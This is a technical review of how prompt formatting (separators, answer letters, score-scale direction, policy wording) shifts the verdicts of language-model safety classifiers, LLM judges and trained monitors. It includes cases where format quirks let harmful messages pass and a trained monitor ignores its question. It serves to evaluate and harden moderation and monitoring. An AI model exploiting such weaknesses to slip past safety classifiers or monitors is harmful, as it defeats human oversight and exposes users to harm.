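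In the appendix to Su and colleagues' paper, when all three models receive the same character on MMLU, Qwen has the highest accuracy with 25 characters and Gemma with the other five, including the newline. Llama can come first only if the models receive different characters. These results support a narrower claim than Su and colleagues make when they write that the choice of character can put any model in the lead.

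Model size had no consistent effect on the spread. Going from the 8B to the 70B Llama model reduced it from 18.3 to 16.1 points on MMLU but raised it from 29.1 to 40.0 on CommonsenseQA. On the third benchmark, ARC-Challenge, the spread was much smaller, at 5.8 points for the 8B model and 2.6 for the 70B.

OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, 45.6 points, and this depends heavily on two characters. It scored 33.0 percent with "?" and 48.9 percent with ":", but at least 61 percent with each of the other 28. The researchers had to extract its answers from generated text, and they replaced their first extraction rule after it failed to parse them. Some of the remaining drop could also come from parsing errors.

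The set-up may have enlarged the effect for the open models as well. Llama-3.1-8B never scored above 52.0 percent on MMLU in this experiment, whereas *Mind the Gap* reports 67 to 69 percent for the same model without any worked examples. Su and colleagues say they aimed for a consistent procedure rather than the best scores. After they fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary instruction data in a side experiment, its accuracy ranged only from 57.0 to 58.1 percent across all 30 characters. They do not give its range before fine-tuning, so the cause of this stability is unclear, but the result shows that even a small model can avoid a large separator effect.

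### Naming the separator in the prompt

One remedy was a sentence at the top of the prompt stating that the examples are "separated by" the chosen character. Su and colleagues reason that the model then does not have to infer where one example ends. Average accuracy rose for every model they tested, in Qwen's case from 49.7 to 63.9 percent on MMLU. The spread is a different matter. This table gives it in accuracy points, calculated from the paper's full results, before and after the added sentence:

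| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 → 17.5 | 5.8 → 6.4 | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 → 16.5 | 2.6 → 1.7 | 40.0 → 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 → 15.7 | 1.8 → 6.2 | 5.1 → 2.1 |

The spread narrowed in five cases and widened in four. The sentence improved performance with the typical format but did not reliably reduce the effect of format choice.

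It is also unclear how much of the gain came from naming the character. The researchers extended the introduction already in the standard MMLU prompt, but for the other two benchmarks they added a whole introductory sentence. On CommonsenseQA, that sentence also described the input as multiple-choice questions with answers. The largest gains, 25.6 and 27.9 points, came from the two Llama models on CommonsenseQA. A control prompt with the same introduction but no named separator would have distinguished the effect of naming the character from that of the other added words.

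Replacing the newline in the chat template with randomly chosen characters during fine-tuning did not help. The 3B model's MMLU accuracy ended up about two points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and its spread was slightly wider. The researchers suspect this happened because the training data contained no prompts with worked examples.

### Proposed mechanisms

Tokenization is the most direct explanation for the effects of separators and spacing. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that whitespace at the end of a prompt can shift token boundaries and alter a model's behaviour. Tokenization explains how the input changes, but not why one sequence of tokens works better than another.

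Another possible explanation is that separators change which parts of the prompt most influence the output. Su and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on finding a key among several dictionary entries and returning its value. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 percent depending on the separator. They then estimated the influence of individual tokens by removing them and observing how the output changed. The correct key's influence score was 25 percent higher when newlines separated the entries than when spaces did. Newlines may therefore help the model identify the relevant entry, but the comparison covers only two separators in one model, and the higher score could be a result of solving the task rather than a cause.

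A separator's familiarity may also matter. Su and colleagues counted a few separators in a public instruction-training dataset, and 67 percent of the occurrences were newlines. A model that has mostly seen newlines between items may treat them as boundaries more readily than "&" or "?". No experiment has yet tested this properly by varying how often each separator appears in training.

Sclar and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify which of ten formats a prompt had used, with at least 98 percent accuracy, from the model's internal state just before it answered. Tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart also tended to have larger spreads, with a correlation of 0.42 for prompts with one example and 0.56 for prompts with five. Information about the format evidently persists until the model answers, but how it then makes one label more likely than another remains unexplained.

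### Sensitivity as a scoring artefact

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent when they compared the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model read the full answers and marked them, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to about half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method, but twelve values with so small a standard deviation cannot lie more than about 2.5 points apart.)

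One template tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A scorer that compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token then checks the wrong position, because a model following the template would start with "I". *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. Google's Gemma 3 generated "No" while giving almost no probability to the lower-case "no" that the researchers were scoring. Adding "The answer is" to the start of the reply raised the median combined probability of the two candidate answers from about 0.00000003 to 0.595.

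The placement of a space can also change a model's answers. *Mind the Gap* compared scoring multiple-choice answers with the space after "Answer:" included in the prompt and with the space attached to the answer letter. Attaching it to the letter raised MMLU accuracy for all fifteen models, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and one model gained over 11 points on another benchmark. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led MMLU under the first method and Qwen 2.5 72B under the second. Attaching the space to the letter also improved calibration for most models, meaning that their probabilities matched actual accuracy more closely. An operator who applies a threshold to such probabilities could therefore get different verdicts from the two methods even when the most probable label stays the same.

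The results of Sclar and colleagues partly support this explanation. They scored answers in two ways, by checking whether the generated text began with the right answer and by ranking the valid labels by probability. Rigid text matching inflated the measured sensitivity, with 24 percent of single edits changing accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11 percent under ranking. Low accuracy also tended to go with a failure to produce any valid label.

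Changing the scoring method could reverse which format was more accurate. On the stereotype task, replacing the colons with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent when the researchers ranked the labels by probability. With text matching, the version with colons was more accurate, at 61.2 percent compared with 33.2 percent for the version with spaces.

Unreadable answers cannot explain the median spread of 7.5 points, because it comes from the ranking method, which always selects a valid label. The worked examples also showed the label directly after the final separator, which should have made a label the natural next token. Mismatched probabilities could still have contributed to the spread. Finding out would require repeating the same separator edits and having people or a second model mark the full answers. Hua and colleagues marked full answers but reworded whole templates, so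 their experiment does not isolate the effect of the separators.

A model's answers to individual questions can change with the template even when its overall accuracy stays stable. Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On ARC-Challenge, the replies to 14 percent of the questions were right under some templates and wrong under others, although Gemma-2's overall accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48 percent. In moderation, a change like this could mean that the software blocks a message under one prompt and allows it under another.

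### Underspecified prompts

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) instead blame prompt sensitivity on prompts that never state the task, which many earlier studies used. To classify a film review, for example, a researcher might append "All in all, the film was" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Pecher and colleagues compared ten of these minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and listed the labels, on seven datasets and ten models.

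On multiple-choice questions, performance varied by 20 to 30 percent across the minimal prompts and by only 2 to 3 percent on average across the full instructions. Under minimal prompts, the labels often had probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, so the scorer was comparing words the model was very unlikely to write. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompts that gave the labels more probability tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.757). On a news classification task, however, the full instructions did worse than the minimal prompts. Adding two worked examples per class was the most consistent remedy, especially with instruction-tuned models.

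This account fits some of Su and colleagues' results, because accuracy on their CommonsenseQA prompts rose sharply once they added an introduction. It fits Sclar and colleagues' results poorly, since those prompts had both an instruction and worked examples. Pecher and colleagues themselves list that work among the studies that found large effects with well-specified prompts. They reworded whole prompts and did not test small character changes, so clear instructions may protect against rewording but not against a different separator.

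The minimal prompts have little in common with a template such as Llama Guard's, which states the task and the labels. An improvised judge prompt that ends in "This message is" would be far more sensitive to separators and spacing than such a template.

### How safety classifiers read their answers

Several safety classifiers rely on the scoring methods that Hua and colleagues criticize:

| Classifier | How the software reads the verdict | Method in dispute |
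|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, in Meta's model card | Probability of "unsafe" as the first token | Probability scoring |
| ShieldGemma, in Google's paper and any-guardrail | Scores for "Yes" and "No" | Probability scoring |
| Llama Guard, in any-guardrail | Search for "unsafe" in the generated text | Answer matching |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, in any-guardrail | Reply that must end in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE" | Answer matching |

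When a model gives the right answer but the code misreads it, the error is an artefact in a benchmark, but in a moderation system it can let a harmful message through. For example, if a new separator moves probability from "unsafe" to "Unsafe" and the code checks only the lower-case token, the message can pass even though the model classified it as unsafe. It is still useful for an operator to know that the error comes from misreading, because correcting the code that reads the answer is easier than retraining the model.

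Unlike the general models in the experiments, the guards in the table learned in training to give certain labels in a certain position, so under the documented template those labels should normally hold nearly all the probability. This could make the guards less sensitive to separator changes than a general model, but an unfamiliar separator could also take them outside the format they learned. The experiments on general tasks cannot show which effect is stronger.

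### Measurements from 2026

The recent measurement closest to moderation is in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3-8B on five datasets, including two of social media posts labelled for hate speech or offensive language. Replacing a colon and space with a space alone lowered average accuracy by 5.5 points, and replacing them with a tab lowered it by 4.4. Replacing the connector, a newline in the standard prompt, with a space lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, and replacing it with a newline and a tab lowered it by 3.2.

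The standard prompt described the labels and gave five worked examples per class, so underspecification probably does not explain these losses. The averages combine all five datasets, so they do not show how much the two moderation tasks contributed. All four edits also made the model's answers depend more on the order of the examples, though the newline with a tab did so only slightly. With a tab as the separator, the flip rate between a random order and one that grouped the examples by class, highest class first, rose by 15.6 points. Testing separators with only one order of examples could therefore underestimate their effect.

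Wang and colleagues also tested ten larger commercial and open models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but varied only the order of the labels and the order and position of the examples. All ten models changed some answers. No one appears to have published separator tests on models of this class. Newer models have since overtaken several of the ten.

Other evidence suggests that stronger models are less sensitive to format in general. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarizes a 2024 comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which sensitivity decreased with capability but did not disappear. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1,037 questions from a law school admission test with no system prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained format. No model's accuracy varied by more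 than 0.8 points. But the experiment did not vary the separators, and the models answered about 98 percent of the questions correctly, so most of the questions were probably too easy for the format to affect the answers.

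## Answer letters, label words and score scales

A classifier can give its verdict as a word, a letter or a number. When the verdict is a letter, changing the options from "(A) flag, (B) do not flag" to "(A) do not flag, (B) flag" may change a language model's decisions, though it would not change a human moderator's. This is because a language model can favour one letter whatever the letter stands for.

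### Seven benchmarks and two letters

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) turns seven public safety benchmarks into a single task, in which the model chooses (A) to flag the content or (B) not to flag it. Each benchmark contributes 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful. The model answers with the letter and its confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also compares the probabilities of the two letters, as Google does with "Yes" and "No" for ShieldGemma.

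With A meaning "flag", the general-purpose models made very different errors. Averaged over the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. To see how far such tendencies depended on the prompt, Hu retested four models on XSTest, on Ethics (moral judgements about described actions) and on WildGuard (user prompts, some of them adversarial). One variant exchanged the letters. The other reworded the instruction and left the letters alone. Each cell below gives the false alarm rate and then the miss rate, in percent:

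| Model | Benchmark | Original | Letters swapped | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest | 97 / 0 | 33 / 3 | 49 / 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ethics | 100 / 0 | 42 / 17 | 93 / 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildGuard | 68 / 21 | 36 / 12 | 45 / 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest | 21 / 0 | 16 / 3 | 24 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ethics | 12 / 47 | 20 / 25 | 12 / 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildGuard | 12 / 27 | 6 / 33 | 13 / 30 |
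| Gemma-2-9B | XSTest | 34 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 35 / 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Ethics | 26 / 6 | 4 / 46 | 30 / 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | WildGuard | 25 / 12 | 6 / 30 | 30 / 7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | XSTest | 9 / 16 | 5 / 25 | 14 / 4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Ethics | 3 / 80 | 73 / 2 | 6 / 50 |
| OLMo-2-7B | WildGuard | 5 / 33 | 31 / 9 | 17 / 24 |

Some rates barely changed. Rewording changed Gemma's false alarm rate on XSTest by one point, and swapping the letters changed Qwen's rates on XSTest and WildGuard by no more than six points. Each benchmark has about 100 items of each kind, so six points is about six items.

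The largest changes are far greater than the variation between repeated runs. The models always took the most probable answer, and when Hu repeated the main test with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the error rates never exceeded 1.2 points. On Ethics, swapping the letters raised OLMo's false alarm rate by 70 points and lowered its miss rate by 78 points, so at least 74 percent of its verdicts flipped. The share could be higher, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in these rates.

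Hu summarizes the results by error direction, meaning whether a model's false alarm rate is higher than its miss rate. Rewording left the direction unchanged in 11 of 12 cells, and the swap reversed it in four, all for Gemma and OLMo. This measure leaves out large changes in error rates that don't reverse the direction. Llama's false alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97 to 33 percent after the swap and to 49 percent after the rewording, but neither counts as a reversal because the rate was still higher than the miss rate.

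Accuracy can also fail to show the change. After the swap, Gemma's miss rate on WildGuard rose from 12 to 30 percent, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless items, barely moved, from 81.5 to 82 percent.

The choice of answer letters can change how models compare. With the original letters, balanced accuracy averaged over the three benchmarks was 52 percent for Llama and 76 percent for OLMo. With the letters swapped, it was 76 percent for both. Hu therefore holds the prompt and letter order fixed when comparing models. This makes the comparison consistent, but the ranking may apply only to that order.

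The swap test does not cover the study's four dedicated guards, which answered in their own label words. Hu found that these guards raise fewer false alarms than the general models, with rates of 4 to 19 percent compared with an average of 33 percent. Part of that gap may come from the letter that stood for "flag". Llama raises the general models' average considerably, and its false alarm rate fell by at least 32 points on each retested benchmark when B meant "flag".

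### A letter preference as a constant

The simplest explanation is that the model adds a fixed amount to the score of one letter. Let s be the logit gap in favour of flagging that the content alone would produce, and let b be the model's extra preference for A over B. Then:

- If A means "flag", the flag score is s + b.
- If B means "flag", the flag score is s − b.

Averaging the two scores cancels the preference and leaves s. Half the difference between them is b, which estimates the preference. The verdict depends on the letters whenever |b| is larger than |s|.

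Suppose that s = −0.5 for a harmless message, so the model leans slightly towards passing it, and that the model's bias towards the letter A is b = 1.2. The software flags a message if the probability of "flag" is above 0.5. If A means "flag", the score is s + b = 0.7, a probability of 0.67, and the software flags the message. If B means "flag", the score is s − b = −1.7, a probability of 0.15, and the message passes. The average of the two scores is −0.5, a probability of 0.38, so the message passes.

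An operator could average the probabilities instead, which gives 0.41 here. Under this model, both methods always give the same verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but they can differ at other thresholds. At 0.4, for example, the averaged probability flags this message and the averaged logit does not. If the software keeps only the final letters, it has one vote for each verdict and cannot break the tie, but the disagreement is a reason to send the message to a human reviewer.

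A constant preference b acts like a shift in the threshold, so a swap that lowers the false alarm rate should raise the miss rate or leave it unchanged. Eleven of the twelve cells fit this pattern. The exception is Llama on WildGuard, where both rates fell. A constant b cannot lower both rates, so the swap must have changed how the model separated harmful from harmless prompts.

In the table, Llama and Gemma mostly flagged less when "flag" moved from A to B, which suggests they prefer A. OLMo flagged slightly less on XSTest but much more on Ethics and WildGuard, and the increases on those two benchmarks suggest a preference for B. Qwen's changes also differ in direction between benchmarks, so an operator who measures b on one kind of content cannot assume that it holds for another.

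### When averaging fails

If the preference is b₁ in one order and b₂ in the other, the average score is s + (b₁ − b₂)/2. For the same message, with s = −0.5, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1, the scores are 2.5 and −1.5. Their average is 0.5, so averaging produces a false alarm.

A model may favour whichever option comes first, as well as favouring a letter. Swapping the two options so that "flag" changes both its letter and its place in the list cancels both preferences if they are constant. Changing the letters without moving the options cancels only the letter preference. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes most of the bias in multiple-choice answers to the letters and finds that position effects vary more between models and tasks. Hu attributes the reversals for Gemma and OLMo to position, but the published rates do not show whether the cause was position,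 letter or both.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that reversing a list of more than two options removes only part of a letter preference. Suppose a judge chooses whether to allow (A), label (B), restrict (C) or remove (D) a post. Reversing the list swaps the options under A and D and those under B and C. Adding each option's log scores from the two orders cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D. It doesn't cancel a preference for the outer letters, A and D, over the inner ones, because each option either stays on an outer letter or stays on an inner one.

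Ok and colleagues tested this on 41 versions of open models and 12 general benchmarks, none of them for moderation. They counted a question as flipping if the model's choice changed as they rotated the options through every position. For questions with at least three options, combining each order with its reversal removed about a third of the flips. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. The equivalent in moderation would be a harmful message that used to pass in only one order and now passes in both.

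*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* introduced PriDe, a method that needs less computation. It estimates the model's preference for each letter from a sample of questions, then divides that preference out of the model's predictions on the rest. In tests by Ok and colleagues, PriDe removed almost none of the flips, but it made accuracy depend less on which letter held the correct answer. The gap between the best and worst letters fell from 16.7 to 9.6 points with PriDe and to 8.2 with reversal.

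Flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, as the formula predicts. The gap between those two probabilities distinguished flipping questions from stable ones with a median AUC of 0.85, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipping question has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one.

### Why temperature scaling leaves the verdict alone

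Hu found that all six general models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides every logit gap by one number, T, fitted on labelled items. The best T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Dividing a score by a positive number cannot change its sign, so it cannot change the verdict at a threshold of 0.5. In the worked example, a T of 9 turns the scores of 0.7 and −1.7 into 0.08 and −0.19, or probabilities of 0.52 and 0.45. These probabilities are suitably close to 0.5, but the software still flags the message in one order and passes it in the other. At any other fixed threshold, scaling can alter verdicts, but it has the same effect as moving the threshold, because it doesn't change how the items rank.

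If the letter preference b is constant, the operator can correct for it by subtracting b from the score or by setting a separate threshold for each letter order. The operator would not see the need for either correction in a calibration report that covers only one order.

### Trained monitors and new label words

In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (May 2026), Martin and Roger found no such sensitivity in trained monitors. They trained Qwen3 models to classify conversations and agent transcripts with a single token, "1" if the text met the criteria and "0" if it did not. A trained model performed just as well when they paraphrased the prompt or asked for "yes" or "no" instead of the digits. Its answers to individual items were also more consistent across the two output formats than the original model's.

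Training on a classification task may therefore reduce the sensitivity that Hu found in general models, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Martin and Roger replaced the label words without reversing their meaning, since "Yes" and "1" both affirm that the text meets the criteria. An equivalent of Hu's swap would make "0" the label for harmful content.

Martin and Roger also measure performance mainly by AUC, which here is the probability that a harmful item scores higher than a harmless one. A constant preference for "yes" raises every score equally, so it leaves the AUC unchanged but could flip many verdicts at a fixed threshold. The greater consistency on individual items is therefore better evidence of stable verdicts than the unchanged performance is.

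A trained monitor's verdicts can also be stable because it responds too little to the prompt. After training on harm classification, one model was asked "Is the user French?" about similar conversations and answered "yes" for the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before training. Further training on general instructions largely corrected this. A monitor that ignores the question would easily pass a paraphrase test, so the operator should also check that it responds to changes in the question's meaning.

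### Reversed score scales

Judges often give a score instead of a label, and a scale can run in either direction. In November 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested seven judges on five benchmarks with the usual scale and with a reversed one, where 1 means "excellent" and 5 means "very poor". They subtracted each reversed score from 6 to put it back on the usual scale. (One benchmark used ten points, so there they subtracted from 11.)

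The judges also scored every item a second time on the usual scale to provide a repeat baseline. Between 64 and 98 percent of the repeated scores were identical, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The measure of interest is how much less often the judge agrees with itself across directions than across repeats. On SummEval, a benchmark of document summaries, the results for three judges were:

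| Judge | Same score on repeat | Same score after reversal | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |

Reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than two points in 30. GPT-5.4 was among the less affected judges on most benchmarks, but its agreement still fell by 15.5 points on the ten-point scale.

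Safety was the second most affected capability on average on BiGGen-Bench, which scores responses against a separate rubric for each item. On RewardBench, where the rubric combines helpfulness and safety, Gemma-4-31B lost 22.2 points of agreement, while GPT-5.4 lost 1.7. These figures include every change of score, but an operator who flags responses below 3 would see a different verdict only when a change moves the score across that threshold.

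Averaging scores from the usual and reversed scales cancels a constant bias by the same algebra as swapping letters. Suppose the correct score is q and a judge adds d to every number it gives. On the usual scale, the judge gives q + d. On the reversed scale, it gives 6 − q + d, which becomes q − d when subtracted from 6. The average is q. The bias doesn't fully cancel at the ends of the scale. If q = 5 and d = 1, the judge cannot give a 6, so it gives 5 on the usual scale. Its reversed score converts to 4, and the average is 4.5.

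Averaging scores from the usual and reversed scales improved agreement with the benchmark labels in 17 of 21 combinations on the three benchmarks that compare pairs of responses. But averaging any two scores may help, so Kim and colleagues also compared the mixed average with the average of two scores from the same scale, using four open judges. On RewardBench, mixing gave Gemma 2.84 points more accuracy than two scores on the usual scale, but only 0.19 more than two on the reversed scale, so most of the gain for that judge seems to have come from using the reversed scale. Mixing was not clearly better than both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations.

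### Classification heads, generated labels and reasons

A developer can avoid label words by attaching a classification head, a small set of new weights that converts the model's internal state into one score for "safe" and one for "unsafe". Any preference the model learned in pretraining for certain letters or words then cannot directly affect the verdict.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared a head with a generated label on a model with 400 million parameters. They trained it on 29,095 labelled prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset, either by updating all the weights or by LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. A third version generated the label followed by a one-sentence reason. Balanced accuracy on held-out prompts was:

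| Form of the answer | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Classification head | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| Generated label | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Generated label, then a reason | 82.7% | 82.6% |

The differences in overall accuracy between the head and the generated label are too small to distinguish from variation between training runs, so they give little reason to prefer either. The two could still disagree on individual prompts.

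The reason comes after the label, so it cannot influence the verdict when the classifier is in use and must have helped by changing what the model learned. A fixed sentence of the same length brought no gain. With LoRA, the reason also reduced false alarms on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, from 66.0 to 29.1 percent.

In a separate test, Alderete and colleagues used Ministral 3 8B, a general model that received only instructions, and read its verdicts in two ways. With the same prompt, they either took the word the model generated or compared its scores for "safe" and "unsafe". On ToxicChat, balanced accuracy was 80.2 percent with generated words and 84.0 percent with scores. In 3.5 percent of cases the generated answer contained neither label, and the researchers counted it as wrong. On OR-Bench almost every answer contained a label and the two methods gave the same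 error rates, so most of the difference on ToxicChat probably comes from answers that contained neither label.

Asking the same model to add a reason after its label lowered balanced accuracy on WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic harmful and harmless prompts, from 77.7 to 73.2 percent. About 0.2 percent of answers were unreadable in each version. The model wrote its label before the reason, so the extra words in the instruction must have changed the verdicts.

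Capitalization can matter when code reads label scores. Alderete and colleagues used lower-case labels because their small model's tokenizer encodes "Safe" as one token but "Unsafe" as two. Code that compared the first token of each capitalized word would be comparing all of "Safe" with only part of "Unsafe".

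## Rewording and rearranging the safety policy

If a team rewords a safety rule or moves its exceptions without changing its meaning, the classifier should give the same verdicts. But unlike a separator or an answer letter, a policy is the standard that the classifier has to apply, so some verdicts should change when the rule changes. If none do, the judge may be ignoring the policy, as Martin and Roger's trained monitor ignored a new question. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) therefore tested whether judges keep their verdicts when only the wording changes and change them when the rule changes.

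### One policy in two layouts

This invented policy keeps each exception beside its rule:

```
1. The agent must not share a user's personal data, unless
   the user has approved the recipient.
2. The agent must not delete a file, unless the user has
   confirmed the deletion.
3. The agent must not give instructions for making weapons.
```

This version moves the exceptions to a section at the front:

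```
Exceptions
- Rule 1 does not apply if the user has approved the recipient.
- Rule 2 does not apply if the user has confirmed the deletion.
```

Rules
1. The agent must not share a user's personal data.
2. The agent must not delete a file.
3. The agent must not give instructions for making weapons.
```

Under either version, an agent may send a customer's address only to a courier the customer has approved. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, a rearrangement of this kind flipped up to 9.1 percent of a judge's verdicts, beyond those that flipped when they repeated the prompt.

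### Three principles and six rewrites

The judges read a policy and an agent's trajectory, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". The base policy listed six kinds of violation, such as assisting with illegal activity or sharing user data beyond what the user had authorized. Weng and colleagues ask three things of a judge:

- Rubric-semantics invariance: the verdict stays the same if the policy's wording changes and its content does not.
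- Rubric-threshold invariance: if the policy becomes more lenient, verdicts move from "unsafe" to "safe", in proportion to the change.
- Ambiguity-aware calibration: any remaining instability falls mainly on cases about which informed people disagree.

They tested these principles with six kinds of rewrite. Each example is a rewrite of the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

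| Rewrite | Example | Should the verdict stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless..." | Yes |
| Vocabulary | "is prohibited from disclosing confidential data" | Yes |
| Exception placement | Authorized sharing comes first, the violation second | Yes |
| Strength | "should avoid sharing" | Not necessarily |
| Framing | Describes proper handling before unsafe handling | Not necessarily |
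| Irrelevant details | Adds a version number and a review date | Yes |

The trajectories came from ASSEBench and R-Judge, two public collections of agent records with human safety labels. GPT-5.4-mini judged 500 of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 200 each, and Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, of which 245 were usable. These are all small, inexpensive models, so Weng and colleagues also ran a larger one, GPT-5.6-sol, on 200 trajectories. For each trajectory, a judge received the base policy three times and five of the rewrites once each, at temperature 0. A separate test covered the irrelevant details.

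The main measure is the excess flip rate, the flip rate under a rewrite minus the repeat baseline. To estimate its uncertainty, Weng and colleagues drew 10,000 random resamples of the trajectories, keeping each trajectory's results together because they are not independent. They counted a result as statistically significant if the whole 95 percent interval lay above zero. They had decided in advance that an excess above 5 points would matter in practice.

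### The effect of moving the exceptions

This table gives the repeat baseline in percent and the excess flip rates in points:

| Judge | Repeat baseline | Syntax | Vocabulary | Exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

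Moving the exceptions had a significant effect on Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. The 9.1 percent reported in the abstract is for DeepSeek. Its interval runs from 3.2 to 14.6 points, so the true effect could be smaller than the 5 points that Weng and colleagues consider important. Changing the syntax had a larger effect on Gemini, flipping 10.4 percent of its verdicts above its baseline.

Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment later, then tried a third collection of trajectories, ATBench, and a second base policy organized around ASSEBench's risk categories. The excess flip rates for moved exceptions were:

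| Judge | Original test | Later repeat | ATBench | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7 | 2.7 | −0.5 | 6.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

DeepSeek's sensitivity appears in all four columns, while the other judges' results depend on the policy or the date. Averaged over the three equivalent rewrites, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four small judges under the first policy and the most sensitive under the second, so an operator cannot rely on a test of someone else's policy. Gemini's excess for syntax fell from 10.4 to 2.1 points in the later repeat, perhaps because Google had updated the model.

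These figures leave out Gemini's malformed answers, from which the software could not extract a verdict. On the 245 usable trajectories, 153 of Gemini's 735 answers to the equivalent rewrites were malformed. Counting all of them as flips would raise Gemini's average excess in the original test from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

Adding irrelevant details, such as a version number, flipped between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of verdicts. These rates are not adjusted for random variation, and DeepSeek's 5.0 percent is no higher than its baseline for repeated runs. The direction of the flips is better evidence of an effect: nine of DeepSeek's ten and all seven of Claude's went from "safe" to "unsafe", while random variation would usually produce a more even split. A header containing such details may therefore make some judges slightly stricter.

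### Why GPT-5.4-mini's flips were not significant

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7 to 9 percent of its verdicts under each rewrite, but 6.8 percent also changed when it received an identical prompt twice, even at a temperature of 0. Most of the flips would probably have occurred without any rewrite. Across the three equivalent rewrites, the flip rate exceeded the identical-prompt rate by an average of only 1.1 points. The interval for the excess with moved exceptions, from −0.3 to 5.7 points, includes zero.

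Wording may still affect the model's verdicts. Its average excess was a significant 3.2 points on ASSEBench but −2.9 points on R-Judge, so the effect largely cancelled when the two collections were combined. Taken literally, the negative figure means that a rewritten policy reproduced the original verdict more reliably than the original policy did, but it may come from the way the excess was calculated. Weng and colleagues use the majority of three runs as the reference verdict, and a single new run disagrees with a majority less often than two single runs disagree with each other. If they counted flips against that majority, subtracting the full baseline would understate the effect for a noisy judge, and GPT-5.6-sol's apparent stability would also be less certain.

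### Whether the rewrites are equivalent

Three annotators compared each original with its rewrite on six points: the force of the obligation, the behaviour covered, the exceptions, who has to justify an action, the default verdict when the facts are uncertain, and how serious an action must be to count as unsafe. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators judged that it preserved all six points. On the first attempt, 97 percent of the syntax, vocabulary and exception rewrites passed. Weng and colleagues regenerated the rest until they passed.

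The rule requiring unanimity on six points is strict, but the annotators may have applied it leniently. They also found no change on any point in 30 percent of the rewrites meant to change the policy's strength or framing. Some of those rewrites may not have made the intended change, or the annotators may have missed it. It is also unclear why the paper describes 500 annotated pairs, since three equivalent rewrites for each of 500 trajectories would make 1,500 unless some trajectories shared a rewrite.

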